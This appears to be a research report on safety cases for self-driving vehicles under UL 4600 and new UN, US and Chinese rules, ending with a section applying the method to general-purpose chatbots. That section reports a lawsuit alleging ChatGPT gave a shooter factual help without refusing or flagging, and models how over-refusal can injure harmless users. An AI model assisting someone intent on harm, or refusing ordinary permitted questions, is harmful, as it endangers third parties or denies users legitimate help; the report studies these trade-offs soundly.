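Waymo's cars do crash much less often than human drivers. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger), which compares driverless Waymos with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile driven, the Waymos were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, and they ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

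Other vehicles also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often. This is useful evidence about cautious stops, because a car that brakes unexpectedly might be hit from behind more often. Koopman and Widen had imagined a fleet with twice the human rate of such crashes, but the study found that Waymo's rate was below the human rate.

The main difficulty was making the two sets of crashes comparable. Federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, while the figures for human drivers come from state databases of police-recorded crashes. So the researchers read the descriptions of the driverless-vehicle crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Across all the highly automated vehicles they studied, they classed 22% of crash involvements as reportable or possibly reportable. They then divided the crashes by the miles driven.

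These judgements could be wrong in either direction. A company's description might make a crash sound more trivial than it was, which would make Waymo look safer than it is. But human drivers don't report every crash that they should, which makes the human crash rate look too low and Waymo's advantage too small. Crash rates also depend on where and how people drive. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous types of road than on the safest, according to Koopman and Widen. Such differences would have to create a threefold gap in crash rates to explain the whole 68% reduction. Comparing vehicles within the same areas makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. The results apply only to the driverless vehicles in the study, and the researchers say that reading descriptions by hand won't remain practical as fleets grow.

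A low average crash rate limits how many crashes of any one kind there can be, but that kind can still be more common than it is with human drivers. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 reportable crashes, 2 of them near school buses, while Waymos have 32, 6 of them near school buses. Waymos would then have 68% fewer crashes overall but three times as many near school buses. Koopman and Widen imagine an extreme case, a technology that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They admit that the example is too specific to be likely.

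The average crash rate doesn't set even an upper limit on harm that occurs without a crash. The rate doesn't rise when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for ten minutes, or when one passes a school bus and narrowly misses a child. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that Waymo opened its statement on the school-bus recall by expressing pride in its record, but that didn't address this kind of harm.

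The average still matters for deciding what to do about the hazard. If Waymo had left Austin's streets at school times, human drivers would have made some of the same trips. In the January incident, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's. Replacing robotaxis with human drivers could have made children less safe, which is a serious argument against the suspension the school district wanted.

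A fall in total harm is a much weaker argument against fixing the software. Koopman and Widen expect people to object to a recurring kind of harm that a company could prevent at reasonable cost, even if total harm has fallen. One correction can also change the behaviour of thousands of cars, which is not possible with human drivers. Consistent with this view, NHTSA looks for specific defects and patterns of incidents, and historically has not weighed them against a vehicle's overall benefit.

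It is unclear whether Waymos pass stopped school buses more often than human drivers do. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, when Waymo's system was driving some two million miles a week, so the rate was roughly one per 1.2 million miles. The citations leave out violations that nobody recorded, and miles are a poor measure because many trips never go near a school bus. A fair comparison would use the share of stopped school buses that each kind of driver passes. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the NHTSA filing doesn't give the figures.

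## Safety cases by vehicle developers and demands from regulators

Developers of robotaxis and driverless trucks usually keep their complete safety cases private, but several have published *frameworks*, which set out the main claims without the evidence for a particular vehicle. Outsiders can see from a framework which kinds of danger a developer plans to look for, but not how well it has dealt with them.

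### Edge Case Research's open framework

Edge Case Research, the firm behind the original proposal for UL 4600, published a template in 2024 that other developers can adapt. At the top, Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, put the claim that the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in its ODD. Three branches support it:

- "Live It Right": the organisations that build and run the vehicle have a strong safety culture and manage safety well.
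- "Engineer It Right": they designed and tested the vehicle rigorously against the hazards they identified.
- "Operate It Right": they find and deal with hazards that appear in service.

Engineering alone can't make the safety case for a new fleet, because the fleet hasn't driven far enough to demonstrate a low crash rate. Wagner and Carlan therefore combine several reasons for confidence: testing, engineering rigour, safety culture and feedback from the road. They also say a developer may not set low initial goals just because it expects later updates to fix the bugs, or neglect ordinary functional safety just because good practice for machine learning is still developing.

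The engineering branch includes hazards that arise without a fault. The team lists possible losses and the hazards that could lead to each one, then works back to the causes with a *fault tree*, a diagram of how causes combine. The tree can include ISO 21448's triggering conditions, such as clothing that the perception software tends to miss, alongside hardware failures and software defects.

Here is a small tree with invented numbers. People step into a vehicle's path 20 times per million miles. Each time, there is a 1 in 10 million chance that a camera fault hides the person. One person in 1,000 wears clothing that the software finds difficult, and it misses 1 in 100 of those people, which makes a chance of 1 in 100,000. The vehicle then misses people at a rate of

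20 × (1 / 10,000,000 + 1 / 100,000) = 0.000202 per million miles,

or about once every 5 billion miles. The clothing accounts for 99% of that, so a tree restricted to faults would understate the danger about a hundredfold.

The operating branch includes a claim that the rates in the tree match those on the road. If vehicles in service failed to detect 1 in 20 people in difficult clothing instead of 1 in 100, the developer would have to raise its estimate about fivefold. It could then improve the software or add an operational control, such as routes that avoid school zones and cycle lanes.

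The tree depends on the initial list of losses, so a team that lists only collisions will leave out blocked ambulances. The 2024 framework left out security, which Wagner and Carlan planned to add.

### Waymo's three layers

The method that Waymo (2020) described leads to a decision instead of a formal top claim. The company approves a deployment when it judges that the system is ready for the new conditions without unreasonable risk. It bases that judgement on three layers:

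- The hardware layer covers the vehicle, sensors and computers, including backup brakes and steering and a planned response to each failure.
- The behavioural layer covers the driving software.
- The operations layer covers the running of the fleet, including remote assistance, coordination with emergency responders and the handling of problems from the field.

Most hazards that arise without a fault belong to the behavioural layer. Waymo evaluates the software on three capabilities: avoiding crashes, completing trips without a driver and obeying the rules of the road. Its engineers start with a hazard analysis, run the software through selected scenarios and then simulate large deployments. For these simulations they replay recorded drives, or calculate what the car would have done if a test driver hadn't taken over.

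Waymo later published a safety case framework whose top goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. According to Wagner and Carlan's summary of the 2023 version, the framework divides hazards into architectural, behavioural and operational. Driving past a stopped school bus is clearly a behavioural hazard, and a remote assistant's wrong answer is probably an operational one. Waymo therefore had a category for each problem about two years before both occurred in Austin, but its cars still passed the buses.

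### Aurora's trucking framework

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, acquired Uber's self-driving unit in 2021 and took over its safety case framework. Aurora's top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Wagner and Carlan list the five claims below it in the 2023 version:

- The vehicle is proficient in normal operation.
- The vehicle is fail-safe.
- Aurora continuously evaluates and improves the vehicle and its safety processes.
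- The vehicle is resilient to reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The enterprise is trustworthy.

Only the fail-safe claim is mainly about faults. If a truck misread roadworks even though all its sensors were working, that would count against its proficiency. If another driver swerved into its lane, the truck's response would come under resilience.

Some hazards don't fit under a single claim. Suppose a truck hits someone and then pulls over with the person underneath, as Cruise's robotaxi did. The collision may have been an unavoidable event, but the danger afterwards comes from the truck's decision to pull over, and no part has failed. If separate teams handle proficiency and resilience, each may leave this hazard to the other, as teams working from separate standards can.

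### Adding ISO 5083

ISO 5083 is a newer document on the design and validation of automated driving systems. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends using it with UL 4600, on the grounds that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for self-driving vehicles.

In their account, UL 4600 contributes the structure of claims, argument and evidence, which covers the vehicle, its infrastructure and the developer's processes, as well as guidance on engineering tools and safety culture. ISO 5083 contributes design principles, risk criteria and measures for validating the system, and also covers cybersecurity.

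Combining UL 4600 with ISO 5083 is most useful where UL 4600 leaves the level of acceptable risk open. A developer could take its type of risk criterion from ISO 5083 and use UL 4600 to argue that the whole item meets it, but someone would still have to justify the number set for acceptable risk.

Mudunuri and colleagues report that ISO 5083 defines a safety case as proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments. "Proof" is a strong word here because, as Wagner and Carlan point out, safety arguments are usually inductive, so true premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it.

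### Who follows UL 4600

Companies that draw on UL 4600 are easier to find than companies that demonstrably conform to it. Gatik, whose autonomous trucks deliver for Walmart and other companies, calls it the "ideal foundation" for its safety case framework. The quotation comes from UL Standards & Engagement, which has an interest in promoting the standard. Edge Case Research designed its template to help developers comply. In 2020, Waymo discussed UL 4600 among several approaches and found none fully sufficient on its own.

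None of these statements is a claim of conformance, and without certificates, outsiders cannot reliably compile a list of conforming companies.

UL 4600 remains voluntary, but regulators and legislators increasingly want some kind of safety case, and a developer could use UL 4600 to prepare one.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The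 two dates may refer to different regulations.

Manufacturers must operate an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The draft requires, for example, that the system's driving not cause a collision, but it sets no numerical performance limits.

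The UN rules extend beyond malfunctions. The regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists performance in normal, critical and failure situations among the guidance topics. Consumer Reports (2026) noted in comments to NHTSA that the draft also covers reactions to priority vehicles and unreasonable disruption of traffic. A robotaxi that blocked an ambulance would therefore raise questions under the rules even if all its parts were working.

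Some details remain unsettled. In October 2026, Britain identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident in such a model. A developer would also struggle to build a fault tree like Edge Case Research's, which traces hazards to separate functions such as perception and planning.

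### The American proposals

The UN rules don't automatically change American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each signatory should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and notify the UN in writing if it can't. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt it. One likely obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, whereas a safety case calls for judgement.

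NHTSA is working on objective standards. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency plans to define driving competencies and tests to measure them before President Trump's term ends. If one test involved a stopped school bus, a car that drove past it would fail even if nothing in the car had malfunctioned. Such tests can therefore cover hazards that arise without a malfunction, but only those that someone has thought to test.

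NHTSA is also replacing its 2017 voluntary guidance. The replacement may include chapters on safety cases, emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, and the agency is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA dropped AV STEP, another voluntary programme, for evaluation and transparency, on 25 June 2026. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called for mandatory safety management systems, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Such systems govern how a company handles safety, but they do not replace an argument that a particular vehicle is safe.

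Two bills would require manufacturers to argue that their vehicles are safe. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, they would have to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* adds that each version of the driving system would need a safety case before sale, and that the case would have to include the system's operational design domain (ODD) and hazard analyses. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that a House panel advanced the bill in February. The BUILD America 250 Act would require makers of automated commercial vehicles to argue that their vehicles are at least as safe as those without automated driving.

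A rule can require a developer to write a safety case without requiring a regulator to approve it. Brooks (2026) objected in testimony to Congress that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

### China's mandatory standard

China published its standard GB 44721:2026 on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 vehicles, which need no human input within their ODD. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

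Under China's safety rules, a self-driving system must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). This benchmark covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because an attentive driver notices roadworks and ambulances. The national standards build on the UN regulation and add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Public summaries do not make clear whether manufacturers must also submit a safety case.

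One detailed requirement is that a Level 3 vehicle should aim to stop at the roadside, where it won't obstruct traffic, if its user fails to take over. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. After the Cruise accident, a developer should also consider exceptions other than severe failures.

| Rules | Status | Is a safety case required? | Are hazards without malfunction covered? |
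|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted June 2026 | Yes | Yes, including normal driving |
| NHTSA's planned standards | In preparation | The plan centres on tests of behaviour | Yes, for the behaviours tested |
| NHTSA's new guidance | In preparation; voluntary | A chapter is possible | Several possible chapters concern them |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Bill; advanced by a House panel in February 2026 | Yes, if enacted | Depends on the scope of the hazard analyses |
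| China's GB 44721:2026 | Applies from July 2027 | Unclear | Yes, through the human-driver benchmark |

### Objections to safety cases

Developers who write their own safety cases also largely decide what "safe" means in them. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Defenders usually point to independent assessment, whose value depends on the assessor's independence and powers. A UL 4600 assessor may work for the same company as the developers. Under the UN rules, a regulator can evaluate the evidence, audit the company and require more tests. Such a review is a much better safeguard, provided the regulator has staff who can find the weak points in a long technical argument.

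Safety cases also lack a common pass mark. The UN and Chinese rules compare the vehicle with a careful human driver, but Consumer Reports considers this insufficient without objective criteria. For example, regulators would have to decide how many collisions a careful driver would avoid in a given set of scenarios.

Supporters can reply that a numerical limit is of little use if nobody can check it. Wagner and Carlan expect all safety performance indicators to be within their limits when a fleet enters service, but admit that confidence in those results will be low because data are scarce. A legal limit on deaths per mile would face the same problem. Pass/fail tests work better for specific behaviours, such as stopping for a school bus. Regulators therefore have good reason to require tests for known dangers and a safety case for the rest.

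Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft supports her concern. It caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the Nimrod fleet had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that people had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", and that this had undermined the safety case.

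UL 4600 offers some protection against this bias. Its prompt elements direct the team's attention to dangers, and a safety performance indicator can show that a claim is false. Wagner and Carlan also invite readers to send them "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. But developers choose many of their own indicators and may favour those unlikely to embarrass them. An outsider with access to the raw data and the job of finding flaws in the safety case would be a stronger check.

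Long lists of prompts can also lead to box-ticking, where a busy team writes a plausible sentence beside each entry and considers the work done. An assessor who examines the technical substance can catch some weak answers, and monitoring may expose others once vehicles are on the road.

Wagner and Carlan propose "live" safety cases, in which software adds new evidence, checks claims against it and identifies which parts of the argument a design change affects. This addresses the problem of safety cases becoming outdated as the vehicle changes. It could also make box-ticking easier, because a screen of claims marked green is reassuring even if an important claim is missing. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that live safety cases take considerable work, and that when an indicator crosses its limit, companies will have to weigh safety against keeping vehicles in service.

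### Evidence that safety cases reduce harm

There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce harm. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. But it also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and introduced other new rules in the following years, so comparing accidents before and after can't isolate the effect of safety cases. Waymo has a safety case framework and a low crash rate, but it also uses many sensors and tests extensively, and nobody knows how its cars would have performed without the framework.

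The evidence is better for one component, monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research, presented by the European Commission in October 2026, that tested possible safety performance indicators on a data set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, it would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The time remaining before a collision scored 0.832.

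These indicators could help a developer notice dangerous driving before it leads to a crash. However, the data came from human drivers, and the distance to the vehicle ahead is little help in detecting whether a parked robotaxi is blocking a fire station.

A more direct test would compare safety cases with later incidents. For each serious incident, a regulator could check whether the developer had identified the hazard in advance and what it had done about it. The regulator could then check whether developers with more complete hazard logs had fewer incidents per mile. Authorities that apply the UN rules will be well placed to do this because manufacturers must give them both a safety case and reports on vehicles in service.

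## A general-purpose AI model measured against UL 4600

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many kinds of task. People can come to harm through such a model even when it works exactly as its developer intended, and UL 4600 covers this kind of danger in vehicles. The standard's wording may not apply to language models, but its method might still be useful for them.

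### The wording of the scope

UL 4600 originally had a wider stated scope. In April 2020, UL described the first edition as a "generalized autonomous system standard framework" with light road vehicles as its concrete example. UL expected many of the prompts to suit other ground vehicles and even other types of autonomous system, but it had not tried to write full lists of prompts for these or to separate the general prompts from those about road vehicles. The third edition limits the scope to safety arguments "for vehicles that can operate in an autonomous mode".

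The wording probably changed with the third edition, in 2023, but it could have changed with the second, in March 2022. One catalogue entry for the second edition contains the sentence about vehicles, while another has the older wording. The first entry also mentions platoons, which fit the trucks that UL added in 2023, so the catalogue may have copied the later text into the earlier record. UL Standards & Engagement listed updated terminology among the second edition's changes, but not a narrower scope.

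Even under the wider wording, UL doesn't seem to have had chatbots in mind. UL's *Intent and key principles* describes the standard's subject as "fully autonomous systems that move" and mentions mining, farming and light drones as well as cars. Koopman's unofficial answers on Safe Autonomy, which he updated in September 2021 while the first edition was in force, refer to the automated and autonomous parts of a vehicle's functions. A language model on its own falls outside the third edition, and the argument for including it under the first was weak.

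A model can still come under UL 4600 as part of a vehicle. If a robotaxi used a language model to plan its routes, and safety depended on those routes, the model would be part of the item. The safety case would then cover the model's use in that vehicle, but not its other uses.

Most chatbots would still fall outside UL 4600 if "vehicles" were replaced with "AI systems". UL 4600 is written for items that work from a defined starting state to a defined end state without human intervention, and it excludes operation controlled from outside the item. When a chatbot answers a question, the user decides what to do with the answer. An AI agent that books travel or runs code on its own fits better, because its user sets the task much as a passenger names a destination.

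### An accurate answer that helps someone do harm

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public. A user asks what happens when someone takes a common sleeping pill with alcohol, and the chatbot correctly answers that the combination can make a person dangerously drowsy. The user then slips the pill into an acquaintance's drink, and the acquaintance ends up in hospital. The chatbot gave the kind of answer its developer wanted, and the leaflet in the pill's box carries the same warning.

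American courts are considering a much graver dispute over accurate answers. After a mass shooting at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025, the *Madison Askins complaint* (2026) alleged that OpenAI's ChatGPT had told the gunman how his weapons worked and when the student union was busy. It faults the chatbot for failing to refuse, flag or report the conversations. OpenAI had already said, after Florida's attorney general announced an investigation, that ChatGPT "provided factual responses" from public information and did not encourage harm, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. In a related case, the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported. The litigation continued in October 2026 with a dispute over whether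 free speech protects OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A safety case has to argue that the risk is acceptable, and a ruling on liability wouldn't settle that question.

In the sleeping-pill example, the acquaintance's injury is a *loss* under UL 4600, whoever was to blame. Some of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern users who suffered delusions, which count as losses only if "injury" includes psychological harm. A chatbot's contribution to an injury is also harder to establish than a car's. A car that runs someone over has plainly helped to cause the injury, but the poisoner might have found the same information in the pills' leaflet. A safety case for the chatbot would have to estimate how much its answers add to the risk from information people can already find.

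UL 4600 would most plausibly count the answer as a *hazard* because it is a potential source of loss, even though nothing malfunctioned. But the same answer protects a careful user who was about to have a drink, so the developer can't just log it as a hazard and remove it. The log entry has to combine the answer with a user who intends harm, and the developer needs a similar entry for every subject on which accurate information can hurt someone.

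The idea of the *item* carries over well. For a public chatbot, it would include the model, the instructions the company adds to each conversation, the filters on requests and answers, and the staff who review reports and suspend accounts. A developer who tested only the model would overlook much of what protects the public and could miss failures in how the parts work together, such as a filter flagging a conversation that nobody reads.

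### Recognising misuse

Unlike ISO 21448, UL 4600 covers reasonably foreseeable abuse as well as misuse. A poisoner's use of a chatbot is foreseeable, but the chatbot may have no way to tell that the user is a poisoner.

Koopman and Widen want automated vehicles to enforce their limits against misuse. For example, a car intended to drive itself only on motorways should refuse to do so on a road with cross-traffic. The car can check its position against a map, but a chatbot may receive the same question from a nurse, a worried parent and a poisoner, and the question alone may not show which of them is asking.

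Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly argues that, in the FSU case, someone afraid of school shootings could also have asked what would happen after one. The complaint relies instead on the subjects taken together, which could reveal more than any single question. Reason replies that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT had access to the earlier conversations during the later ones. Whether to provide that access is a design decision that a safety case would have to justify, since a chatbot that keeps no record of earlier conversations can't detect a pattern across them.

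Refusing every suspicious request has its own cost. Here is an example with invented numbers. In one year, a million people ask the chatbot about the pill and alcohol, and 10 of them intend to drug someone. A filter refuses 90% of those 10 and 1% of everyone else:

10 × 0.90 = 9 dangerous users refused

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 harmless users refused

Fewer than one refusal in a thousand affects a dangerous user. Suppose 6 of the 9 dangerous users find the information elsewhere, so the filter prevents 3 poisonings. If 1 in 5,000 of the harmless users mixes the pill with alcohol because the chatbot didn't answer, and is seriously injured, the filter causes 2 injuries and is barely worthwhile. At 1 in 2,000, it causes 5, and the chatbot would be safer without it. A refusal can therefore move risk from one group of people to another, as a robotaxi's cautious stop does when it blocks an ambulance.

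### A usage policy as an exclusion

AI companies commonly prohibit certain uses of their products. OpenAI, for instance, responded to lawsuits over another shooting and several suicides by saying that it has a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist in violence, as WNYC reported. In UL 4600's terms, such a ban resembles leaving snow out of a vehicle's ODD, and it creates the same duty to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a ban on helping users to injure others, the safety case would need claims such as these:

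- The product recognises prohibited requests at a known rate, including requests that users have reworded or spread over several conversations.
- Recognition leads to an effective response, such as a refusal, a human review or the suspension of an account.
- The harm from prohibited requests that get through is acceptably low.
- The harm from refusing legitimate users is acceptably low.

The policy itself isn't evidence for any of them. It is like a sign at the start of an unpaved road, whereas in UL's example a map and a geofence keep the vehicle away.

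Testers could provide some of the evidence by posing as users with harmful aims and counting how often the chatbot helps them. This count could serve as a safety performance indicator, but it would cover only the approaches the testers had thought of. Real-world harm is harder to count. A robotaxi's sensors usually record a collision, but a chatbot's developer may never learn of a poisoning unless the police or a lawsuit connect it to a conversation. A year without known injuries would therefore be weak evidence that the ban was working.

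The exclusion is also harder to define than one on a road. Surveyors can check which of a city's streets are unpaved, but nobody could check every message a user might send. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but even the meaningful ones are too many to check.

This contrast has limits, because mapping the roads doesn't reveal everything that may happen on them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every driving situation and calls for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. A chatbot's developer could likewise test broad classes of request. The larger difference is that a vehicle can physically detect many of its boundaries, while whether a question is permitted may depend on a purpose that the user hides. Unlike snow on a road,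 users also respond to enforcement, for example by rewording a request that the chatbot has refused.

### Khlaaf's ODD for AI systems

Heidy Khlaaf wrote *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* for the security firm Trail of Bits. The paper appeared in March 2023, the same month that UL published its edition for vehicles, and adapted the ODD for AI in general, including models that handle both text and images. Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* presented the result as a framework for all AI-based systems.

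Khlaaf starts from the idea that a system can cause harm while doing what its developers intended. AI researchers often equate safety with *alignment*, meaning that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf regards alignment as a type of system requirement, and says that safety engineers have to look for harm even when a system meets its requirements. In one of her examples, a self-driving car must reach the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet this requirement by cutting in front of a van, so a separate safety requirement forbids crossing a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

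A hazard analysis is meant to find cases like the poisoner before anyone has thought of them, and Khlaaf considers it necessary however good the developer's intentions are. An alignment researcher could reply that an aligned model wouldn't have answered, because helping a poisoner is contrary to human values. That is fair if the developer has already thought of the poisoner.

Khlaaf's ODD has five categories:

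- the application or domain, such as health, law or finance;
- users and agents, from the end user to the people who label training data;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as its data or its interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race, age or disability;
- assets, such as data, computing power, money and staff.

The assessors choose one application, consider how the categories might combine and enter each hazard in a table. They rate its severity and likelihood, add measures to reduce the risk and rate it again. In one sample entry, a skin cancer classifier may miss cancers because its training data did not properly represent patients with non-white skin. In another, workers suffer mental distress from labelling hateful material. Neither harm requires a fault, and the second can occur before the product has any users. Khlaaf's severity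 scale is broader than UL 4600's definition of loss because it explicitly includes manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination.

Choosing one application makes the work manageable, but there is still a lot of it. Without their subdivisions, Khlaaf's lists contain 8 kinds of user or agent, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which gives

8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations.

All 17 of her sample domains together give more than 108,000 combinations. Many will be irrelevant, and a team could dismiss those quickly, but a tired team might also dismiss relevant ones.

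Khlaaf's categories work more like UL 4600's prompt elements than like its ODD. They help an assessor think of who might be hurt and how, but they don't set a boundary that the product could detect, the way a vehicle can detect snow. They also don't clearly cover the poisoned acquaintance, who never used the chatbot and doesn't appear in its data. Khlaaf encourages companies to add categories, and "third parties" would be a good first addition.

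Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to later research. She points out that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so the methods engineers use for hardware failures don't apply. Without those estimates, a developer could list the hazards but not calculate the total risk that UL 4600 uses to define "acceptable".

### Bloomfield and Rushby's micro-ODDs

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide operating conditions much more finely. They consider machine-learning components too opaque to trust for critical tasks, and would surround them with *guards*, simpler systems that check the AI's behaviour and can intervene.

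Different situations need different guards. In dense traffic, a guard might use forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, a guard that looks further ahead with cameras and slows the car would work better. A *micro-ODD* is a narrow set of conditions matched to one guard. A detector identifies the current micro-ODD and selects the guard for it, which should reduce false alarms and abrupt interventions. The detector has to be very reliable, but its task is much simpler than driving.

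A chatbot could use a similar arrangement. A detector could select a guard based on the topic of the conversation, such as one that compares answers about medicines with approved leaflets or one that tests computer code. This would catch some wrong answers, but it would pass the accurate answer about the sleeping pill, because the topic of a conversation doesn't reveal the user's purpose. Many conversations would also fit none of the micro-ODDs, and the developer would have to decide what the chatbot does in those cases.

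Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem of purpose with a language model that rewrites a text. Its guard may be unable to tell whether the user is a non-native speaker improving their writing or a plagiarist. They say this is partly because language models lack an explicit model of the world. Language models have become much more capable since they revised their report in June 2025, so this argument may now be weaker. But even a very capable guard has only the information the user and the surrounding product give it. A teaching assistant built on a language model can look for plagiarism because its builder knows that the users are pupils.

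According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the developer of a general-purpose AI model has to assure it independently of any application, because it will serve many. Yet they consider assurance impossible without knowing the application and its hazards. The builder of a medical-advice product can block questions about chemical weapons because the product never needs to answer them, but the developer of the underlying model can't block chemistry as a whole because other products need it.

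They recommend that model developers provide "hooks", places in the software where the builder of an application can attach its own checks. They prefer checks outside the model because guardrails inside it depend on the same interpretation of the conversation and may misread a request in the same way the model does.

### Can a model with no fixed application have an ODD?

A safety case under UL 4600 shows that a product is safe for "a particular application in a specified environment", according to ULSE's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. A general-purpose model comes with neither. On this objection, the model has no operational design domain (ODD), so its developer can't argue about what lies outside it.

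*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) takes the opposite view, that any piece of software has an ODD based on its design. It defines the ODD as the combinations of usefulness and operating context that satisfy the design conditions. For example, a simple network of connected devices might be designed to support 10 data packets per second up to a certain level of interference. This definition doesn't help much with a general chatbot, because if the design condition is to give a useful answer to any text, the ODD includes almost every request.

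Each deployed product can have an ODD, even if the model can't. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives the example of an assistant for troubleshooting internet connections, whose domain excludes cake recipes. That assistant could turn away the question about sleeping pills for the same reason, without judging the user's motives. Engineers already define ODDs for AI outside the car industry. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2025 German specification for AI systems in railways and mentions a model that looks for welding defects in images. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

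Even a narrow ODD takes effort to write and maintain. Experts traditionally draw it up by hand early in development, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) says this remains difficult. If the conditions of use drift from those in the ODD, the company may have to retrain the model and revise the ODD, which *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* calls costly and slow.

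The reply is least convincing for the product in the sleeping-pill example, a public chatbot that is deployed but whose company deliberately keeps the domain open. The company could exclude a few subjects, though probably not medicines, because so many people have good reasons to ask about them. A narrow ODD removes this hazard from the internet assistant, where it was already small, but does little about it in the general chatbot. The chatbot's developer would have to depend mainly on the other parts of UL 4600's method, such as the hazard log, the evidence that bans work and monitoring in service.

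### Who answers for the model?

Suppose a company builds a pharmacy assistant on another firm's model. The company can test the assistant, but it can't inspect the training data or stop the developer from changing the model. Because the assistant's safety depends on the model, the model is part of the company's item, so the company needs evidence from the developer, just as a press manufacturer needs evidence from the firm that made the interlock switch.

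A switch is much easier to vouch for than a general-purpose model, though, because it has one function and its maker can measure its failure rate. Nobody can write a complete specification for a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that such a model should perhaps meet a higher standard than any one product built on it, because it faces more demands than any of them. They recognise that this is harder to achieve.

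Separate safety cases can conceal the total risk from a shared model. Suppose 2,000 products use it, and each company shows that flaws in the model will cause no more than one serious injury every 500 years in its own product. Together, the products could cause

2,000 / 500 = 4 serious injuries a year.

UL 4600 recommends adding up the risks of one item, but here the risk is spread over 2,000 items. The model's developer is best placed to add it up, provided the other companies report their figures.

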